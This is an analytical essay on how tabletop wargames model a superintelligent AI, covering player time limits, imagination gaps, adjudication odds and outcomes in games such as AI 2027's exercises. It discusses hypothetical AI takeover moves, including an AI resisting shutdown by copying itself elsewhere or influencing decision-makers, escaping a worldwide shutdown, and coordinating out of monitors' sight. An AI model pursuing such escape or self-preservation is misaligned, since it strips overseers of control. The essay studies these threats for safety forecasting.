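The AI player must also decide what a whole population of AIs does. In the earlier exchange about factions in an AI Futures game, the players defended their focus on the few factions with most of the computing power, though they had tried to include small ones too. In one phase of that game, the best model was not available to the public, and a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, ordinary people had access to frontier AIs. Those AIs did not change the outcome. One participant thought they could have if there had been a pause, but accepted that the game could represent such AIs only coarsely, because nobody can list millions of goals.

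That is a fair defence of grouping the AIs by power, but grouping them does not reduce the work they could do. A faction with half the world's computing power may want only one thing, but it can pursue it in many places at once. If one person plays five factions in a 30-minute round, each faction gets six minutes of planning for up to three months of activity. The player will probably choose one or two bold moves for each faction and leave out thousands of small ones, such as testing every supplier's passwords or writing separately to every member of a legislature. Small AIs that might have warned somebody also get left out for lack of time.

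The facilitator is a second bottleneck. A facilitator who spends ten minutes of each round on rulings for 12 players has 50 seconds for each player. If each of the AI's 1,000 copies tried one action and each ruling took 50 seconds, the rulings for one round would take nearly 14 hours. The rules of *AGI development role-playing game* allow each group at most three actions and set aside five to ten minutes between rounds, if needed, for the organisers to work out what happens next. Limiting actions this way keeps the game moving, but it also limits the AI to as many moves as a person can process.

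Software does not yet seem to remove the bottleneck. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a student wargame in which the faculty used a language model to help with adjudication. One instructor briefed the students on the main results at once, but the rest of the team took another 30 to 60 minutes to deliver the detailed report. The faculty had to read written plans of five to ten pages, which is more than a facilitator takes in when a player describes a move in two sentences. An AI player who tried to use a superintelligence's full capacity would submit far more than ten pages.

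Rounds also prevent the AI from acting while people make up their minds. Suppose a president spends a weekend, about 60 hours, deciding whether to shut down a data centre. At the speeds assumed above, each copy of the AI can do 600 hours of thinking in that time, or 15 weeks of full-time work. If it learns of the discussion, it can copy itself elsewhere or start persuading the president's advisers. In a tabletop round, the shutdown order and the AI's countermeasures usually reach the facilitator together, and the facilitator has to decide which came first.

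In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a committee locks a memory bank used by a misaligned AI. Some readers doubted that the AI would let this happen. One answer was that the committee might decide out of the AI's sight and act before it had time to react. The outcome would then depend on who acts first within perhaps a few minutes, which a game cannot show if each round stands for three months.

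### Where the clock helps the AI

The effects of the schedule described so far mostly make the AI weaker. But having one person play every copy makes it stronger by giving the copies perfect coordination. They never misunderstand an instruction, duplicate work or betray the plan, because one person knows the whole plan. A thousand real copies would have 499,500 possible pairs to keep in agreement. They could avoid most of the communication this requires by organising into a hierarchy, but they would still need some.

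Human overseers may be able to read the messages that AI copies send each other. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the AIs communicate in "neuralese", internal numerical signals that people cannot read, so the researchers can no longer monitor what they are planning. In the other branch, companies keep the AIs communicating in English and watch the messages, and the AIs never manage to coordinate a successful plot. *AI 2027* expresses the hope that real researchers will remember this choice. But if one player in a game decides what all the AI copies will do, there are no messages for the safety team's player to monitor. Kokotajlo's early proposal, which put players in separate rooms and had forbidden words that raised an alarm, dealt with this problem better than a single AI player can.

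Recent evidence suggests that sharing a model does not guarantee that agents will work together. Fortune (2026) reported on simulations by Emergence AI, a company that tests AI systems running continuously for long periods. The company created five simulated worlds, four with a single model each and one with a mixture, and meant each to run for 15 days. Each world had ten agents, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The Claude world was largely stable and had no crime, while the Grok world recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days.

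This is a company's own demonstration with one world per model, and simulated townspeople differ from copies of one AI working on a shared plan. Still, it shows that sharing a model doesn't guarantee cooperation. A player who commands 1,000 copies as one army is therefore assuming discipline that a shared model may not produce by itself.

The schedule can also make plans take effect too soon. A player announces a move, the facilitator rules on it, and its result is in place by the next round. In *The Endgame*, the rules set no explicit limit on what a team could do in a turn. The designer who criticised its equal teams wondered whether a player could build new chip factories in the Texas desert as one action and still do something else in the same turn. The proposed solution is to make teams spend five resources on their moves: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and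 money. New fabrication would need talent, money and time, so an AI could not build a chip industry in a single turn.

Such rules would limit every player, but they matter most for the AI. Other people at the table know roughly how long it takes to pass a law or move an army, and can object when the President's player does either overnight. Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would take to build a robot workforce. If the facilitator accepts the AI player's estimate, the AI benefits from its speed even on tasks that consist mostly of waiting.

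A late starting date also helps the AI. In one AI Futures game, China was unusually competent and worried about AI, and wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance, but the AI still won easily. The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence, which is three rounds if each represents three months. China had only that long to form a plan, win over other countries and persuade the United States to slow down. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively but agreed that it was in a difficult position.

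China also had less computing power and influence than the United States, so the short time was not its only handicap. In an earlier game, the United States led an international pause and the humans won easily. A game's start date probably matters most to players who need to build something first, whether an alliance or a rival computing industry.

A game that begins nine months before superintelligence also gives its players little chance to prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the RAND exercise in which an AI takes control of robots and infrastructure. Before the crisis, participants wanted governments to have fast ways to analyse AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan. If the facilitator does not say what preparations governments have already made, players may assume there are none.

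A game's clock can also shape its conclusions about politics. The essay on *AI 2027* concludes that the scenario's pace would leave no time for grassroots campaigns or safety legislation, so safety would depend on people inside the companies. That follows if the pace is right, but a game that starts late and runs at the same pace will produce the same conclusion almost automatically, even if years of earlier campaigning would have made a difference.

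### Extra time, teams and crowds

The simplest remedy for the lost thinking time is to give the AI player more of it, but this quickly lengthens the game. In a game with eight half-hour rounds, doubling the AI player's time adds four hours if everyone else has to wait. Organisers can rarely ask senior officials for another half-day. Even Intelligence Rising, where nobody plays the AI, takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

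Organisers could instead give the human roles less time. If they had three minutes per round and the AI player had 30, the AI would have a ten-to-one time advantage without making the game longer. But three minutes would leave the human roles too little time to bargain properly with each other, and that bargaining is the part of the exercise with the best evidence behind it.

Extra time is probably better used to prepare before the event. Five people spending a working week on the AI's strategy would put in 200 hours. Spread over eight rounds, that is 25 hours per round, 50 times what the official's player gets. The team could study power grids, draft persuasive messages and plan for likely responses. But its plans would go out of date as soon as another player did something unexpected, and the AI would then have only half an hour per round, like everyone else.

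A team can also work during the game. Five people playing the AI with twice the usual time would have ten times as many player-hours as the person playing the official. In hours, this makes almost no difference to a gap of 42,000 to 1. But if each doubling of thinking time is worth the same, a factor of ten is a little more than three doublings out of 15, so the team would recover about a fifth of the gap. The value of a team therefore depends heavily on how quickly the returns to thinking diminish, which nobody has measured for plans of this kind.

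In The Treacherous Turn, the finished version of Kokotajlo's role-playing game, each player usually controls one of the AI's specialisations, according to the guide to the game's web tool. The AI in the introductory scenario has three, which the game's *Downloads* (2023) lists as physical, agentic and epistemic theory. This lets players work on several problems at once. They also have to explain their plans to each other, which restores some of the friction that disappears when one person plays all the copies. That friction may be unrealistic, because three people with different upbringings and opinions could disagree much more than three copies of one model would.

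The web tool also tracks the compute points that players spend on long tasks. A designer can use such points to represent the AI's speed without making anyone think for longer. A system with 1,000 copies could have more points than one with ten, and a task that needs physical experiments could take several turns however many points the players spend. This handles delays well, but the points only allow the AI to know or do something, and the players must still think of what to ask for.

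One commenter on the design for a successor to *The Endgame* suggested letting an online audience play the AI. Viewers would discuss the game together and could process far more than the people in the room. Matching the example above would take 42,000 viewers all working for the full half hour, which is conceivable for a popular broadcast. The audience could match the AI's numbers but not its speed, because each viewer would still have only 30 minutes of consecutive thought. Viewers might also have better ideas than one player, but that is separate from whether they have more time.

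A crowd would also be hard to manage. If 1,000 viewers each made one suggestion in a round, somebody would have to read one every 1.8 seconds to finish. The audience could vote instead, but the facilitator would then receive only the winning move, and thousands of people would share one turn, the same number the President gets.

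## Can a player think of moves that a smarter agent would make?

Giving the person who plays the AI more time and more helpers won't help if nobody on the team thinks of the winning plan. The economist Thomas Schelling called it an "impossibility theorem" that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him."

The remark comes from Schelling's essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling meant it as a reason to play wargames, though out of context it can sound like a reason to distrust them. He agreed that games motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis couldn't produce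 the same insights. An analyst working alone, however, can't surprise themselves the way an opponent can. Someone may plan for a crisis without asking why the other side would disbelieve a promise, and then find out when the opposing player disbelieves it.

Schelling was defending crisis games by 1964, when he, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated drafts inside RAND about the games' strengths and weaknesses. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) links the popularity of these games partly to the novelty of the nuclear standoff, which made policy theorists doubt that earlier wars were much of a guide. Superintelligence is also unprecedented, so the same case for games seems to apply. But Soviet leaders were human, so an American playing one could think of most of the ideas a Soviet leader could, even if the American chose badly among them.

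Schelling's theorem also holds for a group. Twelve players can surprise each other, and playing may give one of them an idea they would never have had alone, but they can't list the things that would occur to none of them. If a superintelligence's best plan is one of those things, it won't come up in the game.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected that we would no longer be able to extrapolate into the future once minds greater than ours exist. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about a more exact version, called Vinge's principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, applies it to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

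If you could always predict where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you could make the same moves and play at least as well as it did. You don't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the same was true of Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up knowing what it would play in order to build a program that played better than they did.

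You may still be able to predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker opponent called Mr. G. An onlooker who has no idea what Kasparov will do next can be confident that the game will end in one of the many positions in which he has won. A draw or a loss would refute this prediction. The onlooker can make it because they know what Kasparov is trying to achieve.

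Some of a stronger player's moves are easy to predict. If Mr. G takes Kasparov's queen and Kasparov can take Mr. G's queen in return, a beginner can guess that he will. Someone playing a superintelligence can probably predict some of its moves in the same way, such as trying to acquire more computing power. But they will miss the moves that make the AI better than a person.

A reader of the Arbital page objected that someone could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper, and that the computer is therefore only faster. The objection is correct in principle, though the reader conceded that the calculation would take unfeasibly long. It also requires a copy of the program, which somebody playing a superintelligence doesn't have, so they couldn't calculate its next move even with unlimited time.

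Vinge is also credited with a rule for novelists, that a character can't be smarter than the author. Novelists can get around this by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, or by arranging the plot so that a detective's guess turns out to be right. Kokotajlo's undo tokens were a version of the first method. A facilitator uses the second when they let a mediocre plan succeed because the AI is supposed to be brilliant.

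Chess is also an easy case, because everyone knows the rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can set a similar limit on what a superintelligence with access to the internet and to people might do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a worse case, where we don't know all the rules and might not recognise a solution even if someone told us about it in advance. Its example is a person from the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. Human psychology could well have rules we don't know, so a superintelligence might find ways to persuade people that would look to us like nonsense. If an AI player somehow proposed one of these, the facilitator would probably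 reject it.

If people can predict only that the AI will get its way, playing the game adds nothing to that prediction, because they could make it before the game began. An onlooker's confidence that Kasparov will win at chess comes from a long record of his games, while confidence in a superintelligence comes from theory. If a facilitator believes the theory and lets the AI win, the result doesn't test the theory.

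A game could still show how people cope, without anyone having to invent the AI's method. The facilitator might announce that the company has lost control of its data centre and that nobody knows how. The players representing the President, the company and China would then have to decide whom to call, what to shut down and whether to believe each other. But they couldn't learn which precaution would have prevented the loss, because that depends on the AI's method.

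### The AI that did not resist

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 puts up little resistance after its developers catch it. The best-documented example of a missing move comes from the discussion of whether Agent-4 would have let a committee lock its memory bank.

A reader asked why, arguing that Agent-4 should have seen the decision coming because it knew the techniques for detecting misalignment and helped run the company's cybersecurity. One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection and said he had considered it before. He suggested that the committee might have acted too quickly for Agent-4, that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not at corporate politics, and that an early escape attempt would have been very risky.

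The reader replied that doing nothing was risky too, and suggested that Agent-4 could instead have prepared to survive a shutdown, arranged for a copy of itself to end up elsewhere, or influenced the people who would decide what happened to it. The reader also doubted that the company could plan, write and test its countermeasure without Agent-4 noticing.

"Perhaps this is lack of imagination on the part of our players," the author answered, "but none of this happened in our wargames." He agreed that the strategies were plausible but was not sure they were low-risk. He thought influencing people was probably the safest, and that it might simply be a reason to consider the slowdown ending less likely. He said the objection was the best the team had received so far.

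A person came up with these strategies and described them in a few sentences of an online comment, so Vinge's principle can't explain why they were missing from the games. The AI players may not have thought of them in the half hour they had, or may have decided, like the author, that they were too dangerous. In some games the question may never have come up, because the AI was aligned or because nobody caught it. The author's remark doesn't show which explanation is right, and nobody can tell without a record of what the AI players considered and rejected.

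According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the team finished the "race" ending first, without aiming for a particular result, and then wrote the slowdown branch because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. That branch needed an AI that people could stop. If AI players in the exercises had regularly resisted being caught, the team would have had a reason to explain why Agent-4 did not. Players did not regularly do this, so the missing explanation was easier to overlook.

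### What 25 games can rule out

About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, according to its introduction. The AI Futures Project has also given counts of more than a dozen exercises behind the scenario and over 30 in total. These counts are consistent with 25 if some of the 30 came too late to influence the text. The author didn't say how many games he meant when he wrote that none of the strategies had appeared, but 25 is a reasonable guess.

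Let *f* be the chance that a particular move appears in one game. If the games are independent, the chance that it appears in none of *n* games is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which the chance of never seeing the move in *n* games, (1 − *f*)^*n*, falls to 5%. For 25 games, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/*n*, which gives 12%. So a move that people make in about one game out of nine has a 5% chance of never appearing in 25 games.

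This counts every game, including those in which the AI had no reason to resist. A game tests whether the AI would resist being caught only if the AI is misaligned and somebody is about to catch it. The project says that the AI is misaligned in some of its games but doesn't say how many.

| Games in which the AI had reason to make the move | 95% upper bound on how often players make it |
|---|---|
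| 30 | 10% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 5 | 45% |

If only five games reached this point, the organisers could have seen no resistance even if players like these resist nearly half the time. The games were also not fully independent, because players came from overlapping circles and the same few people ran many of the sessions. The 25 games therefore probably contain less information than the 25 independent games the formula requires.

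The bigger problem is that all of these bounds apply to human players. For a player to make a move, they first have to think of it and then have to choose it. Call the chance of thinking of it *t*, and the chance of choosing it once they have thought of it *c*. Then

*f* = *t* × *c*

and the 25 games limit only the product. Suppose one player in ten thinks of a certain strategy, and everyone who thinks of it uses it. Then *f* is 10%, and there is a 7% chance that it never appears in 25 games. That would be a little unlucky but nothing strange. A more capable agent that always thinks of the strategy, and judges it as those players do, would use it every time.

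The games therefore give no upper bound for a superintelligence, and running more of them doesn't help. A thousand games without the move would lower the bound for human players to 0.3%, but that could mean either that the move is bad or that almost nobody thinks of it. To find out which, organisers would have to suggest the move to some AI players and see whether they use it. This test would be cheap and would at least measure *c* for people.

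### When a player does find a plan

Even a weak player's success as the AI can be useful evidence, because it gives a lower bound on what the AI could do. If an ordinary person can work out in an afternoon how the AI could escape its developers' control, a superintelligence could work it out too, and might find something better.

If the AI can think of every plan that the human player can, the best plan it can think of must be at least as good as the human's best, because adding options can't make the best one worse. People who test computer security reason similarly. A break-in shows that the system has a hole, but a better tester might succeed where the first one failed.

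This suggests that an AI player's win is better evidence about a superintelligence than a loss is. The AI Futures game that the humans won through an American-led pause shows only that this AI player could not stop the pause with the options they thought of. The AI's easy win against an unusually careful China is more informative, provided that the AI player won with a specific plan that would work outside the game.

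Tabletop exercises often lack an independent test of whether a move works. In chess, the rules determine whether a move is checkmate, so a beginner's checkmate is as valid as an expert's. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator decides, and a plan may work only because of that ruling. If a player announces that the AI has persuaded a general to help and the facilitator allows it, this shows only that the facilitator thought a general could be persuaded.

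There is also no lower bound if nobody names a plan. The players who agreed that an AI hiding on a few computers would eventually expand its power had found no member of *H* that worked, so the game did not support their prediction about *A*.

The assumption that *A* contains all of *H* may also be false for real AI systems. The author defended the slowdown ending partly by arguing that Agent-4 might be superhuman at AI research but mediocre at office politics. If so, a human player who is good at office politics could win in a way that Agent-4 could not. Such a gap is unlikely in a true superintelligence, but the early rounds of most exercises feature less capable systems.

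Finally, the opposition has to be realistic, because a plan that works against a tired participant with half an hour to play the White House might fail against the real one. A plan available to an AI is also dangerous only if the AI's goals give it a reason to use it, and a dice roll usually sets those goals before the game begins.

### The world against Kasparov

One remedy for a player's lack of imagination is to ask more people. If each person has a 10% chance of thinking of a move, and they think independently, a group of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of them will think of it. Real groups do worse, because people who attend the same workshops have read the same essays, so their ideas overlap. Still, ten people would have been much more likely than one player to think of what Agent-4's critic suggested. But asking more people doesn't help if no human could ever think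 of the move.

A famous chess game gives some idea of how much pooling can achieve. On 21 June 1999, Kasparov began a game over the internet against "the World", whose members voted on each move. Each pair of moves took about two days, with 12 hours for Kasparov and the rest for the World. Internet voters had lost easily to Kasparov's rival Anatoly Karpov in 1996, so Microsoft, which hosted the new game, gave them more help. It recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 as coaches, each of whom recommended a move every turn. Kasparov apparently suggested using young players, according to Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*. A grandmaster provided commentary, and voters could discuss the position on a bulletin board.

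*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that three million people visited the site and about 5,000 voted. Between 90% and 95% of the voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. On the bulletin board, 10 to 20 regular analysts did most of the serious work, with help from grandmasters and chess computers. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, gathered their findings into a branching record of possible moves and replies. This saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed argument for the move she recommended. The World followed her advice on every turn from the 10th to the 50th.

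The team played far better than anyone expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Chess Team Quits Kasparov Internet Game* describes the team's tenth move as new to chess theory and a surprise to the champion. The move came from Krush, one of the team's coaches, rather than from the thousands of voters. Krush analysed it and persuaded another coach to recommend it as well, and it won 53% of the vote.

Kasparov surprised the World in return. On his 35th move he put his king in the corner, away from the pawns it seemed to be needed for. Players on the bulletin board had prepared replies to two other king moves, but hardly anyone had considered this one. They were a large group with computers and plenty of time, and they overlooked the move even though their opponent was a human only somewhat stronger than the best players on their side.

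The World could still have drawn, but it lost on 22 October after 62 moves, and some participants blamed the voting. On move 51, the analysts' choice narrowly lost the vote to an inferior move, amid claims that someone had voted many times. On move 52, two coaches and the commentator favoured a different move from Krush's, and theirs won the vote. On move 58, Krush's recommendation arrived late because of an email failure, and the voters chose a move that the analysts already knew was losing.

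Computers have since solved the endgame, and they show that the position was still a draw after moves 51 and 52 but lost by move 58. The losing mistake was the World's 54th move, a pawn sacrifice that Krush and the bulletin board had themselves recommended. Another coach, Etienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have saved the game, so someone on the World's side did think of the right move, but the voters chose a different one.

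A team playing an AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone may come up with a brilliant idea, but the team still has to recognise it, and its most trusted member may prefer another. Later analysis can reveal the error in a chess game, but nobody will calculate whether a plan rejected in a tabletop exercise would have worked. The organisers should therefore at least write down the ideas the team turned down. Language models can add ideas to this list too.

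One game can't show how much pooling adds in general. The World included several grandmasters and used chess programs, and Kasparov had advisers and a computer of his own. The comparison with Karpov's easy win suggests that organisation helped a great deal, but the two games differed in other ways. The World played a close game against the best human player, but it did not play at a superhuman level.

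Pooling human expertise might make very little difference against a superhuman opponent. *AlphaZero*, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero. Its author would bet their life savings that the program would win 100 games before the humans won one. Nobody has run this match, and the bet leaves room for any number of draws. But if the author is even roughly right, a team of the world's best strategists playing the role of a superintelligence would still miss much of what it could do.

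A large team also has trouble keeping its plans secret. After the game, Kasparov revealed that he had read the World's bulletin board during it. If an online audience played the AI, as one commenter proposed for the successor to *The Endgame*, the person playing the President could do the same on a phone.

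## What decides whether the AI wins?

When a player thinks of a good plan for the AI, the facilitator decides whether it works. That decision can matter as much as the plan, because the AI in these games mostly tries to win by hacking, persuading and deceiving, and no rulebook covers those well. The starting conditions also matter, since the organisers decide before anyone makes a move how capable the AI is, how soon play begins and how worried each government is.

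### "My AI persuades the minister"

Suppose the person playing the AI announces that it has persuaded a minister to keep a data centre running. The British military's *Wargaming Handbook* describes several methods of adjudication, and each would treat this claim differently.

In free adjudication, an expert facilitator decides the result of each move by professional judgement. If the AI tries to persuade ministers, for example, the facilitator considers how persuasive it would be and how stubborn they are, then announces the result. This takes seconds and works for any move, but the result depends on one person's beliefs about AI and ministers.

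In rigid adjudication, rules and data fixed in advance determine the result. A designer might let a superintelligent AI persuade a minister whenever a six-sided die shows three or more. Every facilitator would give the same odds, 67%. But the designer would have no data on how often superintelligences persuade ministers, so the number would still be a guess, made before the game rather than during it. Semi-rigid adjudication uses the same rules but lets the adjudicator change or overrule the result.

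Matrix games rely on argument. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* credits their invention in 1988 to Chris Engle, an American psychologist, nearly 20 years before professionals took them up. If the AI tried to influence a minister, for example, its player would have to give several specific reasons why the move should work. The player might argue that the AI drafts the minister's briefings, knows from her messages that she fears losing her seat, and can promise jobs in her constituency. Other players might answer that her civil servants read the briefings too. According to OpAnalytics, the umpire then assigns a probability to each possible outcome and rolls dice.

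A matrix game brings out objections that a hurried facilitator would miss, but it also makes the AI's success depend on how well a person argues. A superintelligence might persuade the minister with an approach that nobody at the table could put into words, and the AI would get no credit for it in the game.

Dice can make any of these methods look more objective than it is, because someone chooses the number a roll has to beat. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, treats the referee's influence and the role of chance as separate features of a game, so a game can have a lot of both.

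Wargamers have struggled with how to decide outcomes since the 19th century. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, writes that the Prussians tried to write rigid rules for calculating the outcomes of engagements. As wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular.

Rules work best when designers have records to base them on. If a marksman hits the target with 80% of shots, a designer can put 80% in the rules. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides by the officer who commands the British military's wargaming school, lists politics, influence and cyber operations among the "unmeasurable" contests, where human nature or a lack of data matters more. An AI player is likely to spend most of the game on these contests.

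Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks the usual methods fail on novel strategic problems. In *Adjudication* (2011), he notes that physics and the statistics of small-unit actions provide rules for possible outcomes, but that there is little experience to draw on for problems such as information war during a regional nuclear conflict. In the 2013 version of the paper, he attributes the failure to two mistakes by designers. They treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when adjudicators are really "dominant players", and they make the players' decisions the main output of the game.

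His criticism of relying on players' decisions seems to conflict with Green's finding that role-players predict real decisions fairly well. But in Green's sessions the players settled the dispute among themselves, and no facilitator ruled on whether a move had worked. In an AI exercise, the person playing the President reacts to a world that the facilitator has partly invented. Green's accuracy figures therefore apply most directly to a single negotiation between people, and apply less as the facilitator makes more rulings.

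### How small differences in rulings add up

Someone who has played two AI Futures games said that an AI in them can effectively take over the world by persuasion early on, while it is very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. The player thought that beyond a certain level of capability, everyone who matters strategically must have AI advisers. The AI exploits any conflict between humans, and the people it has influenced may rewrite its specification to match its values.

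To see how much a facilitator's odds matter, divide a plan like this into four contested steps:

1. Leaders come to rely on AI advisers.
2. The advisers change the leaders' views without anyone noticing.
3. The leaders order a new specification.
4. The safety team lets it through.

If the plan's four steps are independent and each has the same chance *q* of success, the whole plan succeeds with probability *q*⁴. A facilitator who rules each step 90% likely gives the AI a 66% chance of winning, while one who rules each step 60% likely gives it 13%. Both facilitators think each step will probably work, and they might describe their views in the same words, even though the AI usually wins only the first one's game. The plan has an even chance only if each step is about 84% likely.

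The facilitator also decides how many rolls a plan needs and whether the AI may try again after a failure. The table shows how often the plan succeeds under different choices.

| Chance given to each roll | One roll for the whole plan | Four rolls | Four rolls, one retry for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| 75% | 75% | 32% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 13% | 50% |

If each roll has a 60% chance of success, a player who describes a plan in one sentence may need only one successful roll, while a more careful player who explains all four stages of the same plan may need four. The careful player's chance of winning is then about 13%, less than a quarter of the other player's.

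The steps in a plan are seldom independent. An AI that can deceive a president can probably deceive a safety team, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. In the extreme case, where the AI is either good enough for all four steps or for none, a plan with a 60% chance of success at each step succeeds 60% of the time. A facilitator who rolls separately for each step without adjusting the odds makes the AI too weak.

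Leaving out the dice can cause a larger error in the other direction. Many facilitators who rule by judgement presumably announce whatever they think is most likely. If a plan has four steps and each is 60% likely to succeed, such a facilitator announces four successes in a row, so a plan that should work 13% of the time works every time. The *Wargaming Handbook* cautions against a related habit, moderating results towards the average, because it can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck, and in an AI game that plan may be the AI's.

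### How a facilitator steers play

Facilitators also influence which moves the players attempt. In one game of Intelligence Rising, the United States had led a push for an international agreement to stop most AI capabilities research. Alphabet's player broke the agreement and openly pursued AGI. China's player considered only anonymous cyberattacks in response until the game master mentioned, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. China then struck Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View.

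The attack left Alphabet with one unit of "talent", so it could roll only one die for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States responded with strategic nuclear weapons. China then led a global coalition, spent years checking its own AI system for safety, and deployed it successfully on the roll of a ten-sided die.

Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The move caught the game master off guard, and there was no dice roll for secrecy. The game master later thought that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the research and that a roll should have decided whether it did. With that roll, or without the remark about military force, the game might have ended very differently. An outsider who read only the summary would probably attribute the war to the players' ambitions rather than to these details of play.

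D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, which lasted three rounds and set no explicit limit on moves, left even more to its game master. China's team, for example, could launch a cyberattack just by declaring one, and Phoenix trusted players not to give themselves unreasonable powers. The United States and China went to war early. Three players represented the public, and after two rounds of complaining they attempted a coup against the US government. The game ended with the coup's outcome undecided.

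Some playtesters were confused about whether "The AI" was a superintelligence or a group of criminals with hijacked models, which makes fair rulings even harder. Criminals can be arrested and need somewhere to sleep, which may not be true of a superintelligence. If the AI team tries to empty a bank and the facilitator pictures a gang while the players picture a superintelligence, they will disagree about the odds without knowing why.

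Stricter rules would not necessarily make the result more informative. The designer who wants to build a successor to *The Endgame* suggests that the AI faction should gain powers in tiers until, at perhaps the sixth, it is virtually unstoppable unless the entire world drops everything to fight it. The designer thinks a game that is evenly matched from the first turn would be boring and unrealistic. That may be right, and the tiers would probably make a good game. But if the AI then wins most games after reaching the top tier, that result will reflect what the designer believed when writing the tiers.

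### An American pause and a Chinese one

Two AI Futures games show how much the outcome can depend on the roles that organisers write. In the game that the humans won through an American-led pause, the US government was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the participants expect the real one to be. In the game that the AIs won, the organisers gave those traits to China. One person took part in both games and described them afterwards.

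The participant explained the outcomes by what each country could expect without a deal. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, China will probably lose the race, so it will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the game with the American pause, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. If China proposes the pause, the United States can refuse and expect to win the race, at some risk that the AI takes over. A US government that doesn't take that risk seriously sees little reason to agree, and China has nothing to offer it.

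This is the most useful part of the comparison because it concerns bargaining between governments, which people can role-play well, and because a reader can check the reasoning without knowing what a superintelligence would do. It suggests that China could invest heavily in safety and still be unable to stop the race.

The games give weaker evidence about how easily an AI would win. They may have differed in more than which country wanted a pause, because the AI player draws the AI's goals from a distribution. In the China game, the AI strongly sought power, subject to some ethical constraints. If the AI had milder goals in the game where the United States wanted a pause, the pause could have looked more effective than it was. The AI's victory over China also depended on rulings about persuasion, and the participant was unsure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

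The American pause also happened because the organisers wrote the role that way, giving the country with the most computing power a government that wanted to stop. The result therefore supports the claim that humans do well if Washington takes the danger seriously and acts competently. The game can't show how likely Washington is to do so, because the organisers decided that in advance.

### The worldwide shutdown

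In one exercise in Washington, the humans lost even after they shut down AI internationally and unplugged all the servers, according to a participant. The participant recalls a room full of well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. They had a very clear warning, because the AI went conspicuously rogue, but it ended up hiding on a few computers.

Some of that loss happened during play. The governments needed a few months to lock everything down, and by then the AI had escaped. These events depended on rulings about how fast governments can act and how easily an AI can copy itself out, but the players at least had to deal with the consequences.

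The defeat itself was the players' verdict after play had ended. The *Wargaming Handbook* would call this consensual adjudication, in which players and adjudicators decide by collective opinion. They used it to settle the most important question of the exercise. Nobody defended a particular plan for the AI, and the humans had no further round in which to respond.

The game ended with much still undecided. An AI on a few computers could run few copies of itself, and after a worldwide shutdown it would have had trouble finding more hardware. But the participant pointed out that the players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it. Another two or three rounds could have shown whether the humans noticed that problem and what they did about it. The group would at least have had to specify the AI's method and let somebody try to stop it, though this would not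 have shown what a superintelligence would do.

A count of victories should list this exercise as "AI at large when play ended, players expected it to win". Calling it an AI victory would treat the players' prediction as something that happened in the game. The same problem can arise in the AI Futures Project's exercises, because a four-hour session can easily run out of time before anyone has clearly won.

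### From exercise to scenario and back

The AI Futures Project's exercises can also reinforce the opinions about AI built into them, because they informed *AI 2027*, which now sets their pace. Suppose a facilitator believes that a misaligned AI would win 70% of the time and sets the odds to match. The AI will win about seven games in ten, whatever its real chances are. If the facilitator then treats those wins as evidence, they will become more confident in the belief that produced them. A scenario based on those games would pass the same belief to its readers, some of whom will play in or run later games.

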